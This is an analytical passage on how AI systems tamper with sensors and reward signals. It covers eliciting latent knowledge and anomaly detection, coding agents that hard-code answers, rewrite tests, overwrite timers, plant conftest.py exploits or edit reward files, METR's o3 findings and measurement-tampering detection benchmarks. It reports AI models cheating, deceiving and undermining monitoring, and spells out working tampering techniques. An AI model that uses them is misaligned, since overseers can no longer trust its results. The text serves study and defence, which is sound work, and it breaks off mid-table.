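Christiano, Cotra and Xu would rather use that information. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the photograph, or whatever else produces that image. They propose adding a second output, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. The owner could then ask whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal.

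The obvious way to train the reporter is to use cases that people can judge. A weak AI system operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways, while people watch the videos and answer the questions. The hope is that the reporter will go on to answer harder questions correctly, but two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag.
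- The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

Suppose the SmartVault plans to let the thief leave with the diamond and cover the lens so skilfully that nobody could tell. The human simulator answers that the diamond is on the pedestal, because a person would think so, while the direct translator answers that it isn't. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sets out the same contrast in a table. If the owner uses the human simulator to choose plans, the search will again favour any plan that fools people.

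Better training examples can rule out some untruthful reporters, but not all of them. One proposal in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of 12, 17 and 90, so notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred flaws, gets it right. The second reporter will fail only later, when the SmartVault uses a flaw that no person could have thought of.

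Another way to tell the reporters apart is to look for odd patterns in their answers. Suppose that, overall, the SmartVault stops the thief 1% of the time and fools the camera 1% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera, so it assigns these plans a 49% chance of fooling it. People can see the memory access but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance at 1%.

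For these plans, the predicted video shows a diamond about half the time. The human simulator explains this as a person would, treating a fooled camera and a successful defence as equally likely. It gives each a probability of about 25% and almost never reports both together, though they would occur together about 6% of the time if they were independent. The direct translator instead reports 49% and 1%, and treats the two as independent. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers show the negative correlation. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also describe how a bad reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation.

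In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, though his co-authors had different views.

### Can the question go ahead without the boundary?

People can find out what a system knows without classifying what it did. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone without anyone deciding whether the photograph counts as part of the camera or part of the room. Moving the photograph gradually from the lens to the pedestal makes the classification harder but doesn't change the report. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, Cotra adds that people don't need to understand how the thief took the diamond, as long as they can understand that it is gone.

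*Eliciting latent knowledge* sets borderline cases aside. In one example, someone replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06. People can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, but a reporter's answer that the chair looks unchanged because nothing happened to it is clearly wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to eliminate clear errors like this one first.

Even so, somebody has to choose what to ask. Consider a direct translator that answers every question correctly:

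| Situation | Will the image show a diamond? | Is the camera's view of the pedestal clear? | Is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph over the lens, diamond gone | Yes | No | No |
| Glass replica on the pedestal, diamond gone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Photograph over the lens, diamond safe | Yes | No | Yes |

An owner who selects plans by the first question is using the image rule, and the reporter adds nothing because the predictor already supplies the image. An owner who asks only about the view will accept the replica. An owner who asks only about the diamond is using the diamond rule and will accept a plan that keeps the diamond safe but leaves the camera useless.

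Even the last question may be too vague. If a thief replaces the diamond with another real one of the same size and quality, a jeweller may be content to hear that there is a diamond in the vault, but somebody storing a grandmother's ring won't be. The reporter can't determine which of them is right.

This research can proceed without settling the boundary between sensor and environment, but it still needs an intended reward, because choosing which fact to ask about amounts to choosing that reward. Somebody must decide what outcome they want before the reporter can supply the information that the outcome test lacked.

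### The usual reason for a good reading

We could ask why the image shows a diamond, instead of whether the diamond is there. *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists innocent and faked explanations for a video of people who look safe. The video may not come from the camera, the camera's light detectors may have failed, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the figures may be machines built to look human. The same list works for the diamond, and it follows the chain that the engineer examined in the mechanism test.

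Christiano developed this idea, under the name mechanistic anomaly detection, in a note for ARC published in November 2022. The first step is to collect cases known to involve no tampering and find what normally explains the prediction that the image will show a diamond. The second is to check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new case.

On an ordinary night, the predictor might predict an image of a diamond because it has calculated that the diamond is on the pedestal. On the night of the photograph, it predicts the same image because it has calculated that there is a picture over the lens. A detector that registers this change can raise an alarm without a reporter to translate either calculation into words, so nobody has to solve the human simulator problem first.

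This is close to the mechanism test, but the engineer applies it to the predictor's internal calculations instead of the vault. It should also detect a photograph that the system keeps over the lens as insurance, because the photograph isn't the usual explanation for the image. The outcome test misses this case.

The method raises the question of the intended range again, because somebody has to choose the trusted cases. If those cases include nights when a film crew covered the lens with a photograph, the detector may treat the photograph as normal. If they include only nights with the lights on, it may raise an alarm during a harmless power cut. An alarm shows that the image arose in an unusual way, but the engineer still has to find out whether anyone objects to how it arose.

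She also has to decide whether to examine the system's reasons for acting or the explanation for the camera image. In a comment on the note, a reader, Vaniver, suggested that the important cases will typically involve a system that wants to do things for unusual reasons. But a system that guards the diamond on most nights and hangs a photograph on another may do both for its reward. A detector that looked only at the system's motives could miss the change. The explanation for the image does change, so for sensor tampering it is better to examine the reading than the motive.

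The hard part is defining "reason". *Eliciting latent knowledge* had already proposed comparing the reasons behind a reporter's consistent answers. ARC was probably more excited about this than any other approach, but admitted that it had no good answer to what reasons are. Filan's (2023) interview with Xu about the research also covered a paper on formalising heuristic arguments in mathematics, which give plausible estimates without proof. ARC hoped that a formal account of such arguments would let it define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically. Until that definition exists, engineers can build detectors that respond to unusual calculations, but can't prove that they respond to the right ones.

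### Verdicts on the physical sensors

The verdicts below assume that the vault's owner wrote the diamond rule and that the designers of both simulations wanted one box in the hole.

| Case | Outcome | Mechanism | Incentive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System hangs a photograph over the lens, diamond gone | Receives 1, due 0 | Diamond no longer affects the image | Earns more than honest guarding | Reward tampering, through the input |
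| System hangs a photograph over the lens, diamond safe | Receives 1, due 1 | Diamond no longer affects the image | Protects its reward if guarding fails | Input tampering that has done no harm yet |
| Thief hangs the photograph | Receives 1, due 0 | Same change, but the system didn't cause it | System gains without having acted | Wrong reward, but no tampering by the system |
| System puts a glass replica on the pedestal, diamond gone | Receives 1, due 0 | Camera still shows what is on the pedestal | Earns the reward without guarding | Disputed: reward tampering by the written reward, environment manipulation if the replica counts as part of the scene |
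| Armstrong's robot blocks the controller's camera | Reward rule satisfied, but six blocks in the hole instead of one | Controller can't see the hole, reward rule unchanged | Gains less than 0.01 | Specification gaming, with a disabled safeguard |
| Camera Dropbox agent leaves a box in front of the camera and pushes in another | Receives 2, due 0, before step penalties | Camera can't end the episode, boxes counted correctly | Gains more than 0.5 | Reward tampering if the total for the episode is the reward, otherwise gaming with a disabled sensor |
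| Camera Dropbox agent pushes its only box along the bottom row | Receives 1, due 1, before step penalties | Brief obstruction within the intended range | Gains nothing from the obstruction | Ordinary action |
| SmartVault picks a plan nobody understands, and the predicted video shows a diamond | Unknown | Unknown | Search favours any plan that looks good | No verdict until somebody inspects the vault or has a reporter they can trust |

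## Worked cases: altered tests, timers and graders in coding agents

In the vault example, the camera and the reward program were separate and in different places. A coding agent often works without that separation. It is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished a programming task, and the tests that measure its work may be files in the same folder. The benchmark SWE-bench asks agents to fix real faults in published software. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, notes that benchmarks like this one run their tests on whatever repository the agent leaves behind.

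Suppose a company asks an agent to write a function that sorts a list of numbers. The folder also contains three other files:

- `tests.py` runs the function on ten lists and compares each result with the correct one.
- `timer.py` measures how long the run takes.
- `reward.py` reads the test results and the time. It gives a reward of 1 if all ten tests pass within two seconds, and 0 otherwise.

In Everitt and Hutter's model, the sorting function belongs to the state (S_t), the tests and the timer make up the sensor (Θ^O_t), and `reward.py` is the reward function (Θ^R_t). The task-relevant features are whether the function sorts every list correctly and how long it takes.

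Because this sensor is a program, an engineer can query it as easily as she can query the reward function, by running the tests on code she has broken on purpose. The agent has the same access, so it can run the tests repeatedly, read the correct answers in them, and change them.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an evaluator built on pytest, a common program for running Python tests, as leaky, because pytest runs the model's code and also loads files the model has written. A submission can therefore change how a test behaves without editing the test file.

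### Where gaming turns into tampering

The simplest trick is hard-coding. The agent copies the ten correct answers from `tests.py` into a function that returns the stored answer for each of the ten test lists and returns any other list unsorted. All ten tests pass, and the results are accurate because the function did return those lists in order. If the engineer changes one of the function's stored answers, the matching test fails. The tests never covered an eleventh list, just as the cleaning robot's camera never covered the floor behind the cabinet, so the agent has gamed an incomplete measurement without altering it.

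Next, suppose the function returns an object instead of a list. In Python, an object can define how it compares with other values, and this one is defined to equal everything. All ten tests will pass whatever numbers it contains. The results no longer depend on whether the lists are in order, so gaming has become input tampering.

A wrong list inside the object is invisible to the tests, just as a red ball behind the photograph is invisible to the camera. Someone could object that nothing has changed, since Python has always let objects define their own equality and `tests.py` made the comparison by the usual rule. The same answer applies as to the argument that a covered camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The company could easily state an intended range, for example by requiring the function to return a plain list.

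The agent can break the same link more crudely by deleting the tests' comparisons or changing the expected answers to whatever its function returns. `reward.py` still works and would return 0 for a failed test, but it no longer receives any.

Overwriting the clock is also input tampering, but it corrupts a different input. The function might sort every list correctly but take five seconds, so the agent replaces the timer with one that always reports a tenth of a second. The test results are still correct, and only the reported time is false.

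Finally, the agent can tamper with the reward function rather than its inputs by editing `reward.py` to return 1 in every case. The program then gives a reward of 1 even if the tests accurately report seven failures and the timer accurately reports five seconds.

| What the agent does | Do wrong answers on the ten lists still fail? | Does the timer still follow the run? | Does `reward.py` still return 0 for a failed test? | Verdict by mechanism |
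|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes ten answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specification gaming |
| Returns an object equal to everything | No | Yes | Yes | Input tampering |
| Rewrites the tests | No | Yes | Yes | Input tampering |
| Overwrites the clock | Yes | No | Yes | Input tampering |
| Edits the reward file | Yes | Yes | No | Reward-function tampering |

The outcome test can give a different classification from the top row. If the company's written reward was for a function that sorts any list, the hard-coded function should have earned 0, so it counts as reward tampering under Roger and colleagues' glossary. The same conflict arose with the glass replica in the vault. An analyst who finds hard-coded answers should probably report both what the written reward was and that no link in the chain had changed.

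### Telling the cases apart in practice

The boundary between input and reward function is clear in this example because each file has one job. Real evaluations often combine these jobs. If a single script runs the tests and computes the score, an investigator has to look at which lines the agent changed, and two investigators may disagree about which lines count as input and which as reward function.

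An agent can alter SWE-bench's test results before they reach the evaluator. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) explains that the benchmark restores its listed test files before running them but leaves other files the agent has created. One of these can be `conftest.py`, a configuration file that pytest loads automatically. The researchers wrote one by hand that overwrites the reported outcome of each test, which is enough to pass almost all the tasks. The tests still run and fail as they should, but the evaluator receives a report that they passed. This is input tampering because it resembles replacing the video in the vault's cable.

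*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* offers a way to locate such changes. Alongside the leaky evaluator, the researchers run a strict one that calls the submitted function directly on the same test inputs, without starting pytest, and compares each result with the expected answer as text. An object that compares equal to everything fails because its text doesn't match, and the configuration file has no effect because nothing loads it. A submission that ends the program early also fails.

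A submission that passes the leaky evaluator and fails the strict one has therefore very likely tampered with an input. Hard-coded answers pass both, since both use the same inputs. Catching them requires inputs the agent hasn't seen. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark where the agent can view, edit and run its own test files, withholds a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. For a problem with 20 cases, the agent sees 14, and a function that has only memorised those will usually fail on the other 6.

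Another approach is to set tasks that have no honest solution. *Truthgate* uses tasks from ImpossibleBench, which alters existing coding problems so that no legitimate program can pass. The intended reward is always 0, so any pass means something went wrong. According to *Truthgate*, frontier models often pass anyway, by modifying tests, overloading comparison operators, special-casing inputs or recording extra state. An impossible task makes the outcome test trivial, but someone still has to read the code to find out which of these methods the model used.

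### What o3 did in METR's evaluations

The best-documented early cases come from METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) examines OpenAI's reasoning model o3, mainly on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and HCAST, a larger set. The researchers found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (30.4%) and 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs (0.7%).

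METR also gives counts for each task with a sample description. The last column below applies the mechanism test to those descriptions.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | What the model did | Verdict by mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a fine-tuning script | 21 of 21 | Computed the answer in advance and stored it | Gaming |
| Build a program that solves coding contest problems | 12 of 28 | Replaced the evaluator, or looked for leaked solutions | Tampering if it replaced the evaluator |
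| Speed up a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the grader's timer, or copied the grader's answer | Input tampering if it overwrote the timer, otherwise gaming |
| Hide data in a list of numbers | 6 of 18 | Made a new kind of list with an extra place to store data | Gaming |
| Recover files | 2 of 6 | Ignored the C template and wrote in Python | Broke an instruction, measurement unaffected |

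More than half of the RE-Bench cases come from the fine-tuning script, where o3 hacked in every run. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that the evaluation times the training and compares the resulting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with a reference set, so a script can skip the training and copy the reference weights. This hack doesn't alter a measurement, because the clock is accurate and the weights do match. If METR's sample descriptions are typical, o3 altered a measurement or a scoring program in at most 18 of the 128 RE-Bench runs, or 14%, which is less than half the headline rate.

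One kernel submission combined gaming with tampering. It searched through the programs that had called it, found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. The answers did match, so this part resembles hard-coding. The submission also disabled the synchronisation step that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish. This was input tampering, because the recorded time no longer depended on how long the work took. On another occasion, o3 returned an object that tested as equal to anything the scorer compared it with, much like the one in the sorting example.

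The contest task is harder to classify. In it, o3 replaced the function that evaluates each program with one that always reports success, and a separate script then computed an accuracy of 100%. Input tampering seems the better label, because the script correctly averaged the results it was given. If the evaluator and the script are treated as one reward function, however, this would be reward-function tampering.

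METR's counts are approximate. For RE-Bench, its staff inspected unusually high scores by hand, then read every run in the task families where they had found hacking. For HCAST, they used another model to flag suspicious runs, then reviewed those by hand. When they compared the two methods on older runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two cases, the flagging model alone found two more, and the high-score method alone found one more. METR also counted attempts in the contest task to read an answer file that didn't exist, though these couldn't have changed any measurement.

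The difference between the two task sets may reflect where the boundary lies. METR suggests that hacking was more common in RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though harder tasks or different software around the model could also explain it.

Strictly speaking, none of this was reward tampering, because METR's scores were never fed into o3's training. METR makes this point too, and takes the behaviour as evidence of what o3 learned to do for reward in earlier training. That would fit a habit selected by training, although o3 also seemed to know what it was doing. When METR asked ten times whether its plan in the kernel task matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On the fine-tuning task, its rate of cheating over 20 runs was 80% with or without an instruction not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer had probably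 intended.

METR pays people to attempt the same tasks, and pays more for better scores. It knows of only one person who hacked them the way the models did. But people have easier ways to cheat. A few started their clocks late, which is a manual version of the models' timer tampering.

### From passing tests to editing the reward

There is only weak evidence that a model which hard-codes ten answers would stop short of editing a reward file, even though hard-coding looks much less alarming.

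Reports of language models rewriting their own reward code date back to at least 2024, when Denison and colleagues described the behaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. *Truthgate* cites behaviour ranging from sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, to this kind of direct tampering.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to reward hack in production coding environments. Rogero (2026) summarises the result in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disruption of monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

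In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2026) later trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. The resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. It appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader or a misaligned route to high reward. The researchers chose vulnerable environments on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such models are. Still, a developer who finds only hard-coded answers in the training logs shouldn't assume that the model would leave the reward file unchanged if it could write to it. The mechanism test is based on what an agent changed, which may depend mostly on what it had access to.

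### What auditors and system cards call it

Some recent audit guides classify cases in nearly the same way as the mechanism test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, distinguishes overfitting to visible tests (including hard-coding) from test-oracle tampering (changing tests or expected outputs) and from tampering with the evaluation harness (the software that runs the tests). But one of its cases of test-oracle tampering is an agent that added its own test file despite a constraint on modifying the tests. Unless the grader reads that file, the agent broke a rule without affecting any measurement.

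*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, ranks the same behaviour by severity. Confirmed harness tampering is critical, and hard-coding that affects required behaviour is one level lower. Code that merely detects whether it is running in a test is also critical, even though detection alters nothing. Severity is separate from mechanism, so a guide can reasonably rank a program that behaves well only under test as more severe than one with ten stored answers. Under *TestJack*, evidence of intent from the agent's transcript can only support what the code shows.

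Other judges give every kind of hack the same label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used the language model GLM-5 to label 166 edits and file-writing commands from 42 runs that involved hacking. The judge counts special-casing an input, inspecting the test to decide what to return, and modifying or disabling the test as hacks. It must also name the mechanism, so a reader can separate the cases afterwards, which isn't possible with a benchmark that publishes only the total.

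System cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's capabilities and safety, mostly use broad terms. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists "reward hacking" as a subject of its alignment assessment. According to a web digest titled *Reward Hacking*, the later card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20.0% when instructed not to. Such an instruction had barely affected o3, but the tasks were different.

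OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports instances of "cheating on tasks" as misaligned behaviour. In one case, the GPT-5.6 Sol model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when the script had only assigned the known target value. This is hard-coding, but with the result presented to a human reader instead of to tests. The card describes it as claiming work that the model hadn't done.

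The same card uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) narrows this to "verbalized metagaming", which appears in the model's written reasoning, and adds "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. Hard-coded answers, an overwritten clock and an edited reward file could all be oversight gaming, so an engineer can't determine which file to inspect from the rate of oversight gaming.

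The count would also miss an agent that edits a test without mentioning the grader in its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI has published a rate of 0.0% for Astra on a test that tempts it to cheat on hard problems. OpenAI cautions in the card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

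### One model, three time horizons

How an evaluator scores runs with cheating can change a result by more than a factor of twenty. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how it scored those runs.

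| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

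For example, suppose the model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times, and gets a passing score by cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards the cheating runs, and 70% if they count as successes. The horizon extends to tasks of this length only under the last rule, because the other two rates are below 50%.

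METR defines cheating as improving one's results by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This definition would cover editing a reward file, but neither of METR's published examples involves that. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both actions gave the model information it wasn't supposed to have, but as described, neither altered the test or the score. If the model then submitted an answer it had found this way, the mechanism test would classify the result as gaming, as it does hard-coding.

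Several of the other 2026 cases in Rogero's survey are similar. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and the auditing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful runs. Stealing a rubric or looking up a fix doesn't in itself alter a measurement. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines a July incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Rogero writes that the agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests, but that aim alone doesn't show whether they altered a measurement.

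The outcome test rules out counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success if the aim is to measure how well it solves the tasks. It is harder to choose between counting those runs as failures and discarding them. The first assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and the second assumes that it would have succeeded about as often as in its remaining runs. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. An agent that memorises ten sorted lists may still be able to write a sorting function, and the only way to find out is to run the task again with the answers out of its reach.

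## Testing whether tampering can be detected: the language-model benchmarks

An engineer who suspects a coding agent of tampering can read the code it wrote. But when a system's actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, as with the SmartVault's plans, she cannot tell which good readings to believe. Roger and colleagues built their benchmark for this situation. It tests whether a language model that can predict the readings also contains information about when they are false, and whether an engineer can extract that information without any labelled examples of successful tampering.

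### The task

Each case in the benchmark is a piece of text with several yes-or-no measurements and one yes-or-no fact that the measurements are supposed to track. The cases that matter are those where every measurement is positive. These are real positives if the fact is positive too, and fake positives if it isn't.

In the trusted set of cases, every measurement matches the truth, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted set, some measurements are wrong. A detection method can use the text, the measurements and which set each case belongs to, but it never receives the true labels for untrusted cases. Roger and colleagues use these labels to score the methods and to train a comparison model that shows how well a detector could do if it had them.

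A developer could get data like this by training a system first to imitate people and then with reinforcement learning. Overseers can follow what the system does while it imitates people, so those runs form the trusted set. They may no longer be able to follow what it does after reinforcement learning.

Leaving tampering out of the trusted set makes the task much harder. Roger and colleagues did so because a developer could label such examples only by using a further measurement, and they want methods that work even when a system can tamper with that measurement too. They also decided against asking a chatbot whether tampering has occurred. GPT-4 could answer correctly in at least some of the datasets, but only because people could too. When a model has information that people lack, it is likely to answer as the human simulator would.

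The benchmarks measure detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real positive a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. With ten real and ten fake positives there are 100 pairs, and if the real case scores higher in 93 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give fakes higher scores. The AUROC ignores cases with bad readings. Withholding reward for good work that happens to look bad does little harm, since the system still has a reason to do work that is good and also looks good.

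### Four datasets

The vault in the first dataset is a Python list that initially contains a `Diamond` object. A short program runs one to four actions by a protector, then three to five by a robber. Its last three lines measure the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A diamond scores 5 for both shine and hardness.

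Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for these actions. The easy ones never produce three good readings without a diamond, so the trusted cases use only those. The training data contain 5,000 trusted cases, half of them with the diamond still in place, and 20,000 untrusted cases:

| Readings | Diamond | Share of untrusted cases | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | Present | 40% | 8,000 |
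| All good | Gone | 10% | 2,000 |
| All bad | Gone | 35% | 7,000 |
| Some good, some bad | Nearly always gone | 15% | 3,000 |

In one fake positive, the protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond into the vault, makes the shine reading always return 5, and overwrites the printout so that it always lists a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond.

For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and goes through the transactions. GPT-4 predicts the result of each check, and its answer to whether the account really contains the money serves as the ground truth. In one fake positive, a system called Quantum has two months to make $5 billion. It copies the bank's website, emails the auditor a new address for it, and fakes the transaction records and the voices of the customers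 named in them.

The trusted stories are written in very simple English. The untrusted ones include stories about systems that really make money, but by hacking or forgery, and stories about outsiders who try to make a successful system look like a failure, so a detector that only looked for mentions of crime would do badly.

The text properties dataset is the most contrived. A language model rewrites a passage by following a list of rules, such as adding anger if the language is complex. The task is to detect whether the last rule applies. That rule adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film, and GPT-4 checks the rewritten passage for positive emotions, predictions and films. One fake positive starts from a patent description of a Stirling engine part. The last rule doesn't apply to it, but its technical tone triggers a rule that adds happy anticipation, its scientific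 language triggers one that adds a discussion of prediction markets, and its niche topic triggers one that adds an action film.

The task in the last dataset is to determine whether a Python function is correct, and the measurements are the results of five to ten tests. Roger and colleagues illustrate a fake positive with a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted cases are functions of four lines or fewer.

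### What the datasets count as tampering

The vault example contains both a changed sensor and a changed scene in the same few lines of code. The protector's overwriting of the printout is input tampering, because afterwards nothing that happens to the diamond can affect the printout, and a red ball added to the list wouldn't appear in it either. The rock is a decoy, like the glass replica on the pedestal, because the hardness reading still works. If the engineer added an object with a hardness of 7, the reading would be 7.

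The label "fake positive" covers both because it depends only on the readings and the truth. It is the outcome test, which a program applied 25,000 times. The label also doesn't depend on who was responsible. In one of the sample programs, for example, the robber's code can leave a stone as hard as a diamond.

The copied website and the invented voices in the stories are also input tampering, because they change what reaches the auditor without changing the bank. One prompt asks for a network of sham businesses that appear to trade with the AI system's own business. This is closer to a decoy, since the auditor would be looking at real websites of businesses that exist only for show.

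The other two datasets contain no altered sensors. The rewritten patent description is cheerful and mentions a film, so GPT-4's checks are accurate, and only the reason for the cheerfulness is unusual. The faulty addition function's tests run as written and report the correct results, but they don't include 1 + 2. The function is a bug unless a system wrote it to earn a reward for passing the tests, which would be gaming.

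| Dataset | Model that predicts the readings | Training cases | Typical fake positive | Verdict by mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond vault | Codegen, 350 million parameters | 25,000 | Overwritten printout, hard rock | Input tampering, or a changed scene |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 3,825 | Copy of the bank's website | Mostly input tampering |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 5,313 | Happy tone added by another rule | Changed scene |
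| Function correctness | Codegen, 2 billion | 113,560 | Wrong function that passes its tests | Gaming or a bug |

None of this is measurement tampering in the strict sense, because no system with an incentive to tamper produced it. Roger and colleagues acknowledge this and call their datasets toy versions.

The vault dataset also can't be used to test whether a detector would notice a photograph that a system keeps in front of a camera as insurance. This is because the validation data leave out cases where the diamond is safe but a reading would have been good even if the diamond were gone. These cases make up half of the data that the templates generate, and they remain in the training set. An owner who wants to know whether the cameras still work would need a different test.

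### From predictor to detector

Most of the methods start with a model that Roger and colleagues trained to predict the readings on both sets, including the false ones. These methods then add a probe, a small classifier whose input is the model's embedding, the list of numbers the model computes at a particular point in the text. Here, that is the point where the model predicts whether all the readings will be good. As with the SmartVault's predictor, the hope is that these numbers also contain the information that the diamond has gone.

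One simple baseline trains a fresh model on the trusted set alone to predict whether all the readings are good. In that set, the readings are good exactly when the diamond is there, so the model might learn to predict either. A second simple baseline uses the prediction model itself, unchanged, as the detector. It will rank real positives above fake ones if it is less confident about the readings when something odd produced them.

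A slightly more elaborate method keeps the prediction model fixed and trains only a new probe on the trusted set. This helps if the embedding already represents the diamond separately from the readings, but training still doesn't favor a probe that tracks the diamond over one that tracks the readings.

Probing for evidence of tampering uses the cases where the readings disagree. If the printout lists a diamond but the shine and hardness readings show none, somebody has probably tampered with something. The vault data has 3,000 such cases, and the probe learns to distinguish them from the 5,000 trusted ones. It never trains on untrusted cases where all the readings are good, but the engineer then applies it to those cases, assuming that an overwritten printout looks much the same in the embedding whether or not the other two tricks worked.

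Dirtiness probing instead trains a probe on the cases with good readings, to distinguish the 2,500 trusted ones from the 10,000 untrusted ones. The training data doesn't label which of the 10,000 are fake. The method works if the fakes differ more from the trusted cases than the real untrusted ones do, so that the probe gives them a higher probability of being untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure, or PACE, first removes the direction in the embedding that separates good readings from bad ones. Roger and colleagues find the direction d by subtracting the average embedding of the other untrusted cases from the average embedding of the untrusted positives. With n for d scaled to length 1, each embedding z then becomes

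π(z) = z − ⟨z, n⟩ n

where ⟨z, n⟩ measures how far z extends in the direction n. They then train a probe on what is left, using the trusted set.

A small invented example shows why this can work. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first is 1 if all the readings are good, and the second is 1 if the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake one is (1, 0), and an empty vault with bad readings is (0, 0). If four in five of the untrusted positives are real, their average is (1, 0.8), and that is the direction the method removes. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is 0.8 times the first number minus the second:

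| Case | Embedding | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Real positive | (1, 1) | −0.2 |
| Empty vault, bad readings | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Fake positive | (1, 0) | 0.8 |

On the trusted set, the probe learns that a lower number means a diamond, so it will rank the fakes last, although it has never seen one. If the untrusted set had no fakes, the method would remove the direction (1, 1), and the real positive and the empty vault would both end up at 0, leaving the probe nothing to learn. If half the positives were fake, the gap between the real positive and the empty vault would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. This agrees with an experiment in which Roger and colleagues varied the proportions in the vault data. PACE did better than the other methods when fakes were common relative to real positives, while probing for evidence and dirtiness probing stayed accurate throughout.

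Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It still uses all the cases to train the prediction of each separate reading, but it trains the combined prediction ("all good") without the untrusted positives, the only cases where tampering could have succeeded on every reading. (One sentence in the paper describes the excluded cases as the negatives, but the formula and the later explanation both exclude the positives.) This is meant to make the model base the combined prediction on the diamond and use clues about tampering only for the separate readings. That explanation is doubtful even where the method works, because on the vault, exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 and a version without the extra training on separate readings scored 0.90.

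### Results

Probing for evidence of tampering did best on three of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Best method | Compared with the baselines | Compared with a probe trained on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond vault | Probing for evidence | Much better, as were three other methods | Close or not close, depending on the passage |
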